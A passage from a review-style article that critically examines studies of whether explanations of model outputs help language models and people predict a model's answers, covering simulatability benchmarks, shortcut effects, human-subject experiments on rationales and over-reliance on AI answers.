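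When the prompts used the real class names, Poché and colleagues found no difference between prompts with and without explanations. They suspected that GPT-4o-mini, the predictor, "shortcuts the task and ignores concepts", so they also ran the experiment with codes such as Class_0 in place of the names. With the codes, explanations clearly helped. Two Gemini 1.5 models ranked the methods of finding concepts in much the same order as GPT-4o-mini. This agreement is reassuring only if the three models aren't all taking the same shortcut.

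### The 2026 replication

In September 2026, a group with the same lead author published a replication, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. It covers six datasets: biographies, news articles, two sets of film reviews and two sets of texts labelled by emotion. The biographies and one of the emotion datasets have 28 classes each, so the researchers picked groups of three classes that the task model tended to confuse, such as dentist, physician and surgeon. This produced ten settings in total.

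The replication also tests two other kinds of explanation: a list of the words that most influenced the task model's answer, and a free-text rationale. The task models only classify text, so a separate small language model, Qwen3.5 2B, wrote the rationales. Its rationales could only be guesses at why the task model gave its answer, so this is a weak test of rationales that models write about their own answers.

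Each prompt with an explanation had a matched prompt that was identical except that it left out the explanation. The table shows how explanations changed accuracy for the four predictors. There were three concept prompts and one of each other kind.

| Predictor | Concepts | Influential words | Rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | Significant gain in all three | Significant gain | No significant change |
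| Gemma 4 12B | Significant gain in two | No significant change | No significant change |
| Phi-4 | Significant gain in all three | No significant change | No significant change |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Significant loss in two | Significant loss | Significant loss |

For the first three predictors, average accuracy was between 64 and 68 percent, and concepts generally added 1 to 3 points. These gains were small compared with the variation between settings. Each comparison used 100 pairs of scores, enough to make even a small average gain statistically significant. For example, an average gain of 2 points with a standard deviation of 6 would be highly significant, yet if the gains were normally distributed, explanations would lower accuracy in more than a third of the pairs.

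Llama did worse with every kind of explanation than without one. It was the weakest of the four predictors, which the researchers suggest could be a reason to dismiss its results. Their argument would be more convincing if they had set a minimum standard for predictors before seeing the results.

### Solving the task instead

The researchers propose a shortcut hypothesis for the small gains from explanations, which is that predictors mostly solve the original task themselves instead of working out what the task model would answer.

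The choice of test items makes this easier to check. In both studies, the task model was wrong on half of the selected texts. If c is the share of its correct answers that the predictor matches, and m is the share of its errors that the predictor matches, then on average

score = 0.5 × c + 0.5 × m

A predictor that always gives the correct answer has c = 1 and m = 0, so it scores 0.5. Yet on several datasets, predictors scored above 0.7 after reading only the task description and class names. A score of 0.7 requires c + m = 1.4, and c can't exceed 1, so these predictors must have matched at least 40 percent of the task model's errors. If a predictor matched 90 percent of the correct answers, it must have matched at least half of the errors.

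A predictor can't reach 0.7 by always giving the correct answer, so the shortcut must be to give its own answer, whether or not it is correct. Two classifiers can easily make the same mistake if a text is misleading or its gold label is wrong, so a predictor can score well above 0.5 without any information about the task model.

The clearest evidence of the shortcut comes from IMDB, one of the film-review datasets. With prompts that contained no examples, every predictor agreed with the gold labels more than 90 percent of the time. The paper's summary reports nearly 100 percent agreement across all prompts. But the predictors agreed with the task model on only 45 to 53 percent of reviews, about what they would score by always giving the correct answer.

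Predictions also changed little from one prompt to another. Across all datasets, any two kinds of prompt led to the same answer 77 to 90 percent of the time, even when one contained no explanations or examples. The other 10 to 23 percent of answers changed. Since helpful and harmful changes cancel out in the average, explanations could have a real but mixed effect and still produce only small gains.

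In one case, apt and inapt concepts scored the same. For the class "dentist", one method's main concept included "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth". Another method's was "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty", marked as evidence against the class. Both methods averaged 0.712 on the group of dentists, physicians and surgeons. This is only one group, though, and the second concept has some use, since academic words may well have made the task model less likely to answer "dentist". Over all the settings, the first method was slightly but significantly better.

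The wording of the prompts may also have encouraged the shortcut. The main prompts asked the predictor to assign a class to each text but didn't tell it to imitate another classifier, so solving the task itself was a reasonable response. But when the researchers told predictors to reproduce the classifier's answers even when they disagreed with them, scores generally fell, so the wording alone doesn't explain the result.

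*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* states that these findings "do not establish that explanations are unused". The explanations may have contained little that the predictors didn't already know. Gains were clearest on the harder emotion dataset, where the predictors had to choose between labels such as anger and annoyance. That fits the shortcut hypothesis, but accuracy without explanations was also lower there, which left more room to improve. The predictors had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't reason before answering, so larger models or models that reason may behave differently.

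### Why hiding the class names doesn't solve the problem

Replacing the class names with codes doesn't block the shortcut if an explanation reveals what the codes stand for. The replication's dummy method, "classes-as-concepts", provides only this information.

When codes replaced the real names, the dummy method scored 2.2 points higher than the best genuine concept method and 13.8 points higher than no explanation. With the real names visible, it scored only 0.2 points higher than no explanation. Much of the 13.8-point gain probably comes from prompts without examples, where a predictor that doesn't know what the codes mean can only guess.

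The result also casts doubt on the gains that Poché and colleagues found with codes. A concept described as "Dentistry, teeth" might show the predictor how the classifier makes decisions, or only which code means "dentist".

### Safeguards

The replication recommends several safeguards:

- Include more of the task model's errors, so that solving the original task is not enough for a high score.
- Include a baseline that only leaks the labels, such as classes-as-concepts.
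- Use several predictors, preferably capable ones, and report each one's results separately.
- Repeat the experiment on enough samples, and report the size of each effect as well as its significance.
- Choose new or difficult tasks that the predictor can't easily solve from what it already knows.

Including more errors than occur in ordinary use can reverse the result. Suppose an explanation raises the share of errors that the predictor matches from 40 to 50 percent but lowers the share of correct answers it matches from 95 to 93 percent. When half of the items are errors, accuracy rises from 67.5 to 71.5 percent. If the task model is wrong on only 5 percent of items in ordinary use, accuracy there falls from 92.3 to 90.9 percent. This is another reason to report results separately for items the task model gets right and wrong.

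These safeguards can expose a shortcut, but they don't show whether a predictor can use a good explanation. Testing that requires explanations known to be informative.

### A test with informative explanations

Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) ran such a test in *ALMANACS*. Their benchmark has yes/no questions on 12 safety-related topics, such as moral dilemmas and hiring decisions. They chose questions with no objectively correct answer because a general calculus lesson, for example, could help predict a competent model's answers to calculus problems without revealing anything about that model.

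The predictor, GPT-4, read ten similar questions with the task model's answers, with or without explanations. It then estimated the probability that the task model would answer "yes" to a new question. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the estimate is from the task model's actual probability, so lower scores are better and 0 is perfect.

Mills and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 uses explanations by replacing the task model with a simple formula that they could explain exactly. GPT-4's divergence fell from 0.54 without explanations to 0.30 with a vague description of which parts of the question mattered, and to 0.16 with the formula's actual weights. GPT-4 could therefore use an informative explanation, at least when it had little basis for guessing the answers itself.

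Explanations of real language models did much less. The table shows the average divergence over the 12 topics for two task models.

| Explanation | Flan-Alpaca 3B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Similar question with a different answer | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Rationale | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Influential words, from attention | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Influential words, from integrated gradients | 0.10 | 0.09 |

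Mills and colleagues conclude that no method reliably beat the control without explanations. Vicuna's rationales did worse than the control mainly because of one topic, situational awareness, where they raised the divergence from 0.12 to 0.27. On the other 11 topics, the average was about 0.08 both with and without rationales. Since GPT-4 had used the informative explanations, a likely reason for the null result is that the real ones contained little useful information. But even without explanations, GPT-4's predictions were much closer to the real models' answers than to the formula's, so good explanations had less room to improve them.

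Other experiments show that explanations can change a language model's predictions considerably. In the study by Hong and Roth described earlier, reasoning written by the task model raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy by 18 to 24 points, but it also sometimes misled GPT-5 mini. For a new question about who was thought to have killed Tugh Temür, GPT-5 mini correctly predicted that the task model would answer "El Temür". After reading an explanation in which El Temür had supposedly poisoned someone else, it switched to predicting that the model would call the question unanswerable. GPT-5 mini clearly used the explanation here, even though this made its prediction wrong.

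### Do people and language models make the same predictions?

Even a language model that uses explanations may be a poor substitute for a person. Poché and colleagues acknowledge that there is no proof that people would rank their explanation methods in the same order as the model does. When Hase and colleagues checked LAS, they had already found only weak agreement between people and a T5 predictor on whether individual rationales helped.

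*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) compares how 28 people and a language model predict GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions from StrategyQA. The people's predictions matched the language model's 60.1 percent of the time without explanations and 59.1 percent with them. Predictors with unrelated errors would agree almost as often. People were right about 61 percent of the time without explanations, so a model that was right 85 percent of the time, with errors unrelated to theirs, would agree with them on about 58 percent of questions.

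The average gain from explanations was about 30 points for the weaker model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, 15 for the stronger, GPT-4.1, and only 2 for people. Comparing the models' gains with people's is unfair because the models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while people had to choose yes or no every time.

The table shows how much this matters when GPT-3.5 Turbo read GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning and predicted GPT-4's answers to questions GPT-4 had also written. The fourth row estimates GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy if a coin toss had replaced each refusal to guess.

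| | Without explanation (%) | With explanation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it answered | 56.6 | 91.4 |
| Correct, of those it answered | 84.3 | 88.2 |
| Correct, of all questions | 47.6 | 80.7 |
| Correct, with coin tosses for refusals | 69.3 | 85.0 |
| People, on questions of the same kind | 46.0 | 47.0 |

The reported gain is 33 points, but most of it came from GPT-3.5 Turbo answering more often. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose by only about 4 points. If coin tosses replaced the missing answers, the gain would be about 16 points, still far above the 1-point gain for people. The exact size of the difference is uncertain because the human figures come from only 100 predictions in each condition and cover two kinds of explanation.

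Mills and colleagues found closer agreement between people and GPT-4 overall. Ten people made predictions for 375 questions from five topics in their benchmark, and no kind of explanation clearly beat the control for either the people or GPT-4. But rationales and lists of influential words helped people predict hiring decisions, while GPT-4 did equally well there without them. GPT-4 also predicted better than people on almost every topic. The researchers infer that finding no benefit for GPT-4 is more likely to be misleading about people than finding a benefit is. That may hold for their benchmark, but the StrategyQA results suggest the opposite, because explanations there helped language models a lot and people hardly at all.

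## Do rationales improve people's predictions?

Explanations did little to improve people's predictions in the 2026 StrategyQA experiment. In 2020, Hase and Bansal used two kinds of test and found mostly small gains.

### The same examples, with and without explanations

In the forward test, each participant studied 16 inputs with the classifier's outputs, then predicted its outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the same outputs again. In the counterfactual test, participants saw an input and the classifier's output, and predicted the output for an edited version of the input. In the second round, they also saw an explanation of the original output.

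The classifiers judged film reviews or predicted from personal records whether someone earned over $50,000. There were five kinds of explanation:

- LIME lists the most influential words or features, with weights.
- Anchor gives a condition, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the output will probably stay the same.
- Prototype shows the most similar example the classifier has learned.
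- Decision Boundary edits the input step by step until the output changes.
- Composite combines the other four.

The 32 students completed 39 tests and gave 2,166 responses. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, with 95 percent intervals. The first two result columns split the responses by type of data, and the last two split the same responses by type of test.

| Method | Reviews | Personal records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
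|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only LIME on personal records and Prototype in the counterfactual test clearly improved people's predictions. Even these results are tentative, because 20 comparisons at the 5 percent level would produce about one significant result by chance if no explanation helped.

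People's accuracy rose by an average of 0.2 points in the forward test and 6.1 points in the counterfactual test, where it rose with all five methods. In the forward test, people had to remember the explained examples while predicting, and some said this was difficult. In the counterfactual test, they could read the explanation as they predicted.

One review originally read "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", and the edited version replaced "sucks" with "bothers". LIME had listed "funny" and "moment" as the main positive words, and the edit kept both, so a reader could infer that the output would stay positive. Across LIME and Prototype, correct predictions for this item rose from three of six to five of six. For another review, Anchor's only condition was the word "bittersweet", which the edit removed, so the explanation no longer applied.

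People rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed why the classifier had produced its output. LIME and Composite had the highest average ratings on both types of data, although Composite had no clear effect on accuracy. In the counterfactual test, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points on reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 on personal records. These intervals include zero, but also effects large enough to matter. The analysis also related ratings to whether the second prediction was correct, not to whether the explanation had improved it, so a high rating could accompany a correct prediction on an item that was easy from the start.

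### Useful, not useful or unsure

*Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?* (Joshi, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested free-text rationales on StrategyQA and on OBQA, a set of school-level science questions. Five crowd workers answered each question, read a rationale and answered again. The rationales came from GPT-3 and T5 models, so the results are now of historical interest.

The researchers compared the five workers' majority answer with the gold label. They called a rationale "useful" if the majority was wrong before reading it and right afterwards, "not useful" if the majority was wrong afterwards, regardless of its earlier answer, and "unsure" if the majority was right both times.

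| | Useful (%) | Not useful (%) | Unsure (%) | Possible accuracy gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 17.83 | 35.00 | 47.16 | −17.2 to +17.8 |
| OBQA | 15.26 | 54.88 | 29.85 | −39.6 to +15.3 |

The last column is not in the paper. "Not useful" combines questions on which people stayed wrong with questions on which the rationale turned a right answer into a wrong one. Rationales that misled people lower the accuracy gap, and they could make up none, some or all of this category, so we can't tell whether the gap was positive. Joshi and colleagues nevertheless describe the whole category as misleading.

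The "useful" figure is hard to interpret too, because a rationale can only count as useful if people were wrong at first. On StrategyQA, at least a third of the questions that the majority first got wrong ended up right (17.83 out of at most 52.83). That share is more favorable than 17.83 percent, but it still doesn't show how many answers the rationales changed from right to wrong.

The majority vote also hides some changes in workers' answers. A rationale counts as useful if the number of workers with the right answer rises from two to three, but not if it rises from none to two.

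We can at least recover people's accuracy after reading by adding "useful" and "unsure". On StrategyQA, it differed considerably between the models that wrote the rationales:

| Source of rationales | Model's own accuracy (%) | People's accuracy after reading (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 60.0 | 74.2 |
| T5-3B | 56.7 | 64.8 |
| T5-Large | 67.0 | 55.9 |

The most accurate of the three models wrote the least helpful rationales. This comparison doesn't depend on the missing baseline if people's accuracy before reading was similar for all three models, as it should be on the same questions. The result also suggests that people weren't simply adopting each model's answer.

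A rationale could be useful without being true. One question was whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance, and the correct answer is yes. The rationale dated the start of the movement to the late 1600s, more than two centuries too early, but people changed to the right answer after reading it.

### Would a second look have been enough?

Like language models, people may give a different answer when asked the same question again. Suppose people answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, and a tenth of all answers flip at random on a second attempt, so that four wrong answers become right and six right answers become wrong. By the definitions of Joshi and colleagues, four rationales would count as useful even if every rationale were blank. People may also take the second request as a sign that their first answer was wrong.

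Hase and Bansal argue that any improvement in their second round must come from the explanations, since nothing else changed. But they had no group that answered twice without explanations. Their forward test is somewhat reassuring, because people also made each prediction twice and the average change was close to zero. They also considered regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually low first score to rise on a second attempt. The largest gains came from groups whose first scores were above average or just below it, so regression is unlikely to explain those gains.

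If different people make predictions in each condition, nobody gets a second look at a question, but researchers can't see how any one person's prediction changes. Someone who agrees with an AI may be following it or may have already known the answer. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) criticises earlier research for not measuring reliance against the decisions people make without AI influence, and points to newer approaches that compare each decision with and without AI support.

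A combined design would have everyone answer alone first. The experimenter would then randomly assign each person to see nothing more, the AI's answer, or the AI's answer with its rationale, and ask everyone to answer again. The first group's results would show the effect of a second look, and comparing the second group with the first would show the effect of the AI's answer.

### Scoring a rationale by its help on related questions

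Joshi and colleagues also tested whether a rationale helps people answer questions other than the one it was written for. GPT-3 wrote three kinds of related questions, which people then checked. Some rephrased the original question, some could be answered with the same reasoning but had the opposite answer, and some required similar reasoning about something else. For example, one original question was whether the Moscow Kremlin could fit inside Disneyland, and the human-written rationale gave their areas as 68 and 85 acres. A related question with the opposite answer was whether the Kremlin is bigger than Disneyland.

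When people read useful rationales, their accuracy on related questions rose. Rationales in the "not useful" category often lowered it. This led the researchers to an automatic score, GEN-U, in which two T5-Base networks replace the people. One network answers each related question alone, and the other also reads the rationale for the original question. Each related question receives a score:

- +1 if the answer is wrong without the rationale and right with it
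- 0 if the answer is right both times
- −1 if the answer is wrong with the rationale

GEN-U is the most common of these scores across the related questions. A rationale that only states "yes" can help with rephrased questions but should hurt predictions where the answer is "no", so leaking the answer raises GEN-U less than it raises the score on the original question. However, a score of −1 again covers both answers that stayed wrong and answers that the rationale changed from right to wrong. Taking the most common score also discards information. With six related questions, a rationale that makes two right answers wrong and leaves four right gets the same score as one that makes none wrong.

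On a scale from 0 to 1, GEN-U had an association of 0.227 with the three human categories, compared with 0.035 for whether the model had answered correctly. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that 0.227 is still low, but they used GEN-U as a reward to train T5-Large further and then repeated the human test on StrategyQA.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| GEN-U | −0.315 | −0.26 |
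| Useful (%) | 15.06 | 17.01 |
| Not useful (%) | 44.10 | 40.20 |
| Unsure (%) | 40.82 | 42.79 |
| T5-Large's own accuracy (%) | 67.03 | 65.06 |

People's accuracy after reading the rationales rose from 55.9 to 59.8 percent, while the model's fell by 2 points. The published totals imply about 458 test questions, so people's gain is about 18 questions. If the two results came from separate samples, the margin of error would be about ±6 points, and a gain of 3.9 points could be chance.

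### More confidence, little more accuracy

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, participants again predicted the task model's answer. They were student volunteers, most of whom used language models frequently. The researchers chose 50 StrategyQA questions and made seven follow-up questions for each. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to the original question and predicted its answer to the follow-up, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

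The table compares people's gains with GPT-4.1's. The GPT-4.1 gains are again estimated by replacing refusals to guess with coin tosses, and they cover only GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning. The human gains also cover explanations written after the answer.

| Follow-up question | People without (%) | People with (%) | People's gain (points) | GPT-4.1's gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56 | 54 | −2 | +10.1 |
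| Written by GPT-4 | 46 | 47 | +1 | +7.4 |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58 | 58 | 0 | +8.6 |
| Changes an assumption | 36 | 40 | +4 | +6.5 |
| Adds supporting facts | 76 | 82 | +6 | +0.8 |
| Replaces the key term | 76 | 80 | +4 | +7.9 |
| Changes a word such as "all" to "some" | 82 | 84 | +2 | +10.0 |

By this estimate, GPT-4.1 gained about 7 points on average. People gained most from explanations on the questions with supporting facts, where GPT-4.1 gained almost nothing. But each human percentage comes from only 100 predictions, so the differences between rows may be noise. The detailed results for GPT-4.1 also contain errors. In one row for explanations written after the answer, GPT-4.1 guesses on only 52.8 percent of questions but is right on 56.1 percent of all questions, which is impossible.

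The evidence that explanations improve people's predictions is weak, although the paper's abstract describes the improvement as consistent for both people and language models. With explanations, people got about 15 more predictions right out of 700. Even if the predictions were independent, that gain would be statistically significant only if fewer than about 60 predictions had changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and the paper doesn't report how many did.

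People's average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy barely changed. Practice and a second look may account for some of the rise in confidence.

People's written reasons show how an explanation can help or mislead. An explanation helped when it stated a criterion that applied to the new question. For example, one participant used an explanation about free and reduced-price school lunches to predict GPT-4's answer about who is guaranteed lunch at school. An explanation was less helpful when the new question changed a condition it hadn't mentioned. Some explanations persuaded people to abandon correct predictions because of a detail that didn't determine GPT-4's answer.

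### What the answer does by itself

People who use an AI to help make a decision usually see its answer along with any rationale, so measuring the rationale's own effect requires a condition in which people see only the answer.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation by revealing them in stages. Twenty-seven people solved visual puzzles by finding the missing panel of a pattern. They answered alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing either a written rationale or a heatmap of the important parts of the image.

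| | Alone | With AI's answer | With explanation as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 37.0 | 49.8 | 48.8 |
| Confidence (1–5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The answer produced all of the 11.8-point gain between the first and last stages, while the explanations only increased people's confidence. A study that compared only those two stages might have credited the gain to the explanations.

A second experiment avoided repeated answers by assigning 100 people to five groups of 20. People without AI were right 24.6 percent of the time. The four groups that saw the AI's answer, with or without further information, scored between 53.5 and 60.5 percent and didn't differ significantly from one another. People who read a language model's rationales scored about 57 percent. They would have scored 60 percent by always accepting the AI's answer, because the researchers chose puzzles on which it was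 right six times out of ten.

### When the AI is wrong

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* reports a preregistered experiment in which 308 people each answered eight difficult two-option questions with answers from an AI, half of which were wrong. The researchers varied whether the AI's answer came with an explanation and whether it came with links to sources.

The table also includes a third experiment by Cohen and colleagues, in which 80 people answered logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The AI was right on 60 percent of these questions. Each cell shows people's accuracy first with only the AI's answer, then with the answer and an explanation.

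| Questions and explanations | AI right (%) | AI wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Factual, without sources | 67.2 → 78.2 | 21.8 → 17.2 |
| Factual, with sources | 73.4 → 79.9 | 31.8 → 23.1 |
| LSAT, written by a language model | 62.5 → 89.2 | 27.5 → 47.5 |
| LSAT, written by experts | 62.5 → 68.3 | 27.5 → 36.2 |

On the factual questions, explanations made people agree with the AI more often whether or not it was right. Palod and colleagues found the same pattern with one-sided arguments. Such over-reliance is easy to miss in an average. If the AI is right on a share a of the questions, the overall change without sources is

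change = 11.0 × a − 4.6 × (1 − a)

This is positive whenever the AI is right more than about 30 percent of the time. With sources, the threshold rises to about 57 percent, because the gain is smaller and the loss larger. These thresholds assume that people would respond the same way to easier questions, which is doubtful. The 4.6-point loss is also within its margin of error of about ±6 points, though the 8.7-point loss with sources slightly exceeds its margin of about ±7.

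Some of the increase in agreement may have come from contrast, because every participant saw answers both with and without explanations. Of these participants, 28 wrote that they had rejected the AI's answer when it came without an explanation, and one said that one-sentence answers "felt incomplete". People who had never seen an explanation might have trusted the unexplained answers more, in which case explanations would have increased agreement less.

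The LSAT results are a strong exception. Language-model explanations helped people accept the AI's right answers and correct its wrong ones, raising overall accuracy from 48.5 to 72.5 percent. People who saw these explanations were the only group to beat the AI's 60 percent accuracy, although they still failed to correct more than half of its errors.

The LSAT result needs replication because each group had only 20 people. The paper also gives the same test statistic for overall accuracy and for error correction, so one is probably a copying mistake. Still, the 20-point improvement on wrong answers is larger than its margin of error, which is about ±15 points by a rough calculation from the published percentages.

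Cohen and colleagues conclude that the value of an explanation depends on the task. This may be because an LSAT question contains the text needed to check an argument, whereas few people can check a claim about the water content of human skin. That can't be the whole reason, since the visual puzzles also contained everything needed to solve them. On those puzzles, people who read language-model rationales corrected only 16.2 percent of the AI's errors, the lowest rate among the groups that saw its answer.

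### Explanations that expose errors

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers in the factual experiment contradicted themselves. One supported the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million. People were right 30.3 percent of the time with contradictory explanations and 16.7 percent with consistent ones. The contradictions occurred naturally, so the three questions may also have differed from the other nine in other ways. If the contradictions caused the higher accuracy, a more coherent rationale for a wrong answer would make people less accurate.

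Sources also seemed to help people reject wrong answers, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the AI was wrong, people answered correctly 37.0 percent of the time if they opened a source and 24.2 percent if they were given sources but didn't open any. People who chose to open sources may have been more careful anyway.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes*, Xie, Wiegreffe and Riedl (2022) asked 50 people to judge whether a T5 model had answered questions correctly. The model was right on half of them. Each question required several steps, such as finding out which businessman had co-founded a company and then who his mother was. The researchers asked the model about each step separately and showed people its answers as evidence.

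| What people saw | Judged correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| Question and answer | 58.2 |
| Question, answer and simpler questions | 56.6 |
| Question, answer, simpler questions and their answers | 63.5 |

The published figures imply that people accepted right answers about equally often in the first and last conditions, at 83 and 82 percent. They accepted wrong answers about 67 percent of the time in the first condition and about 55 percent in the last. The simpler questions alone didn't help, so the improvement depended on the model's answers to them. Those answers were further samples of the model's behaviour, not an argument for its main answer. They were right 85 percent of the time when the main answer was right but only 64 percent when it was wrong.
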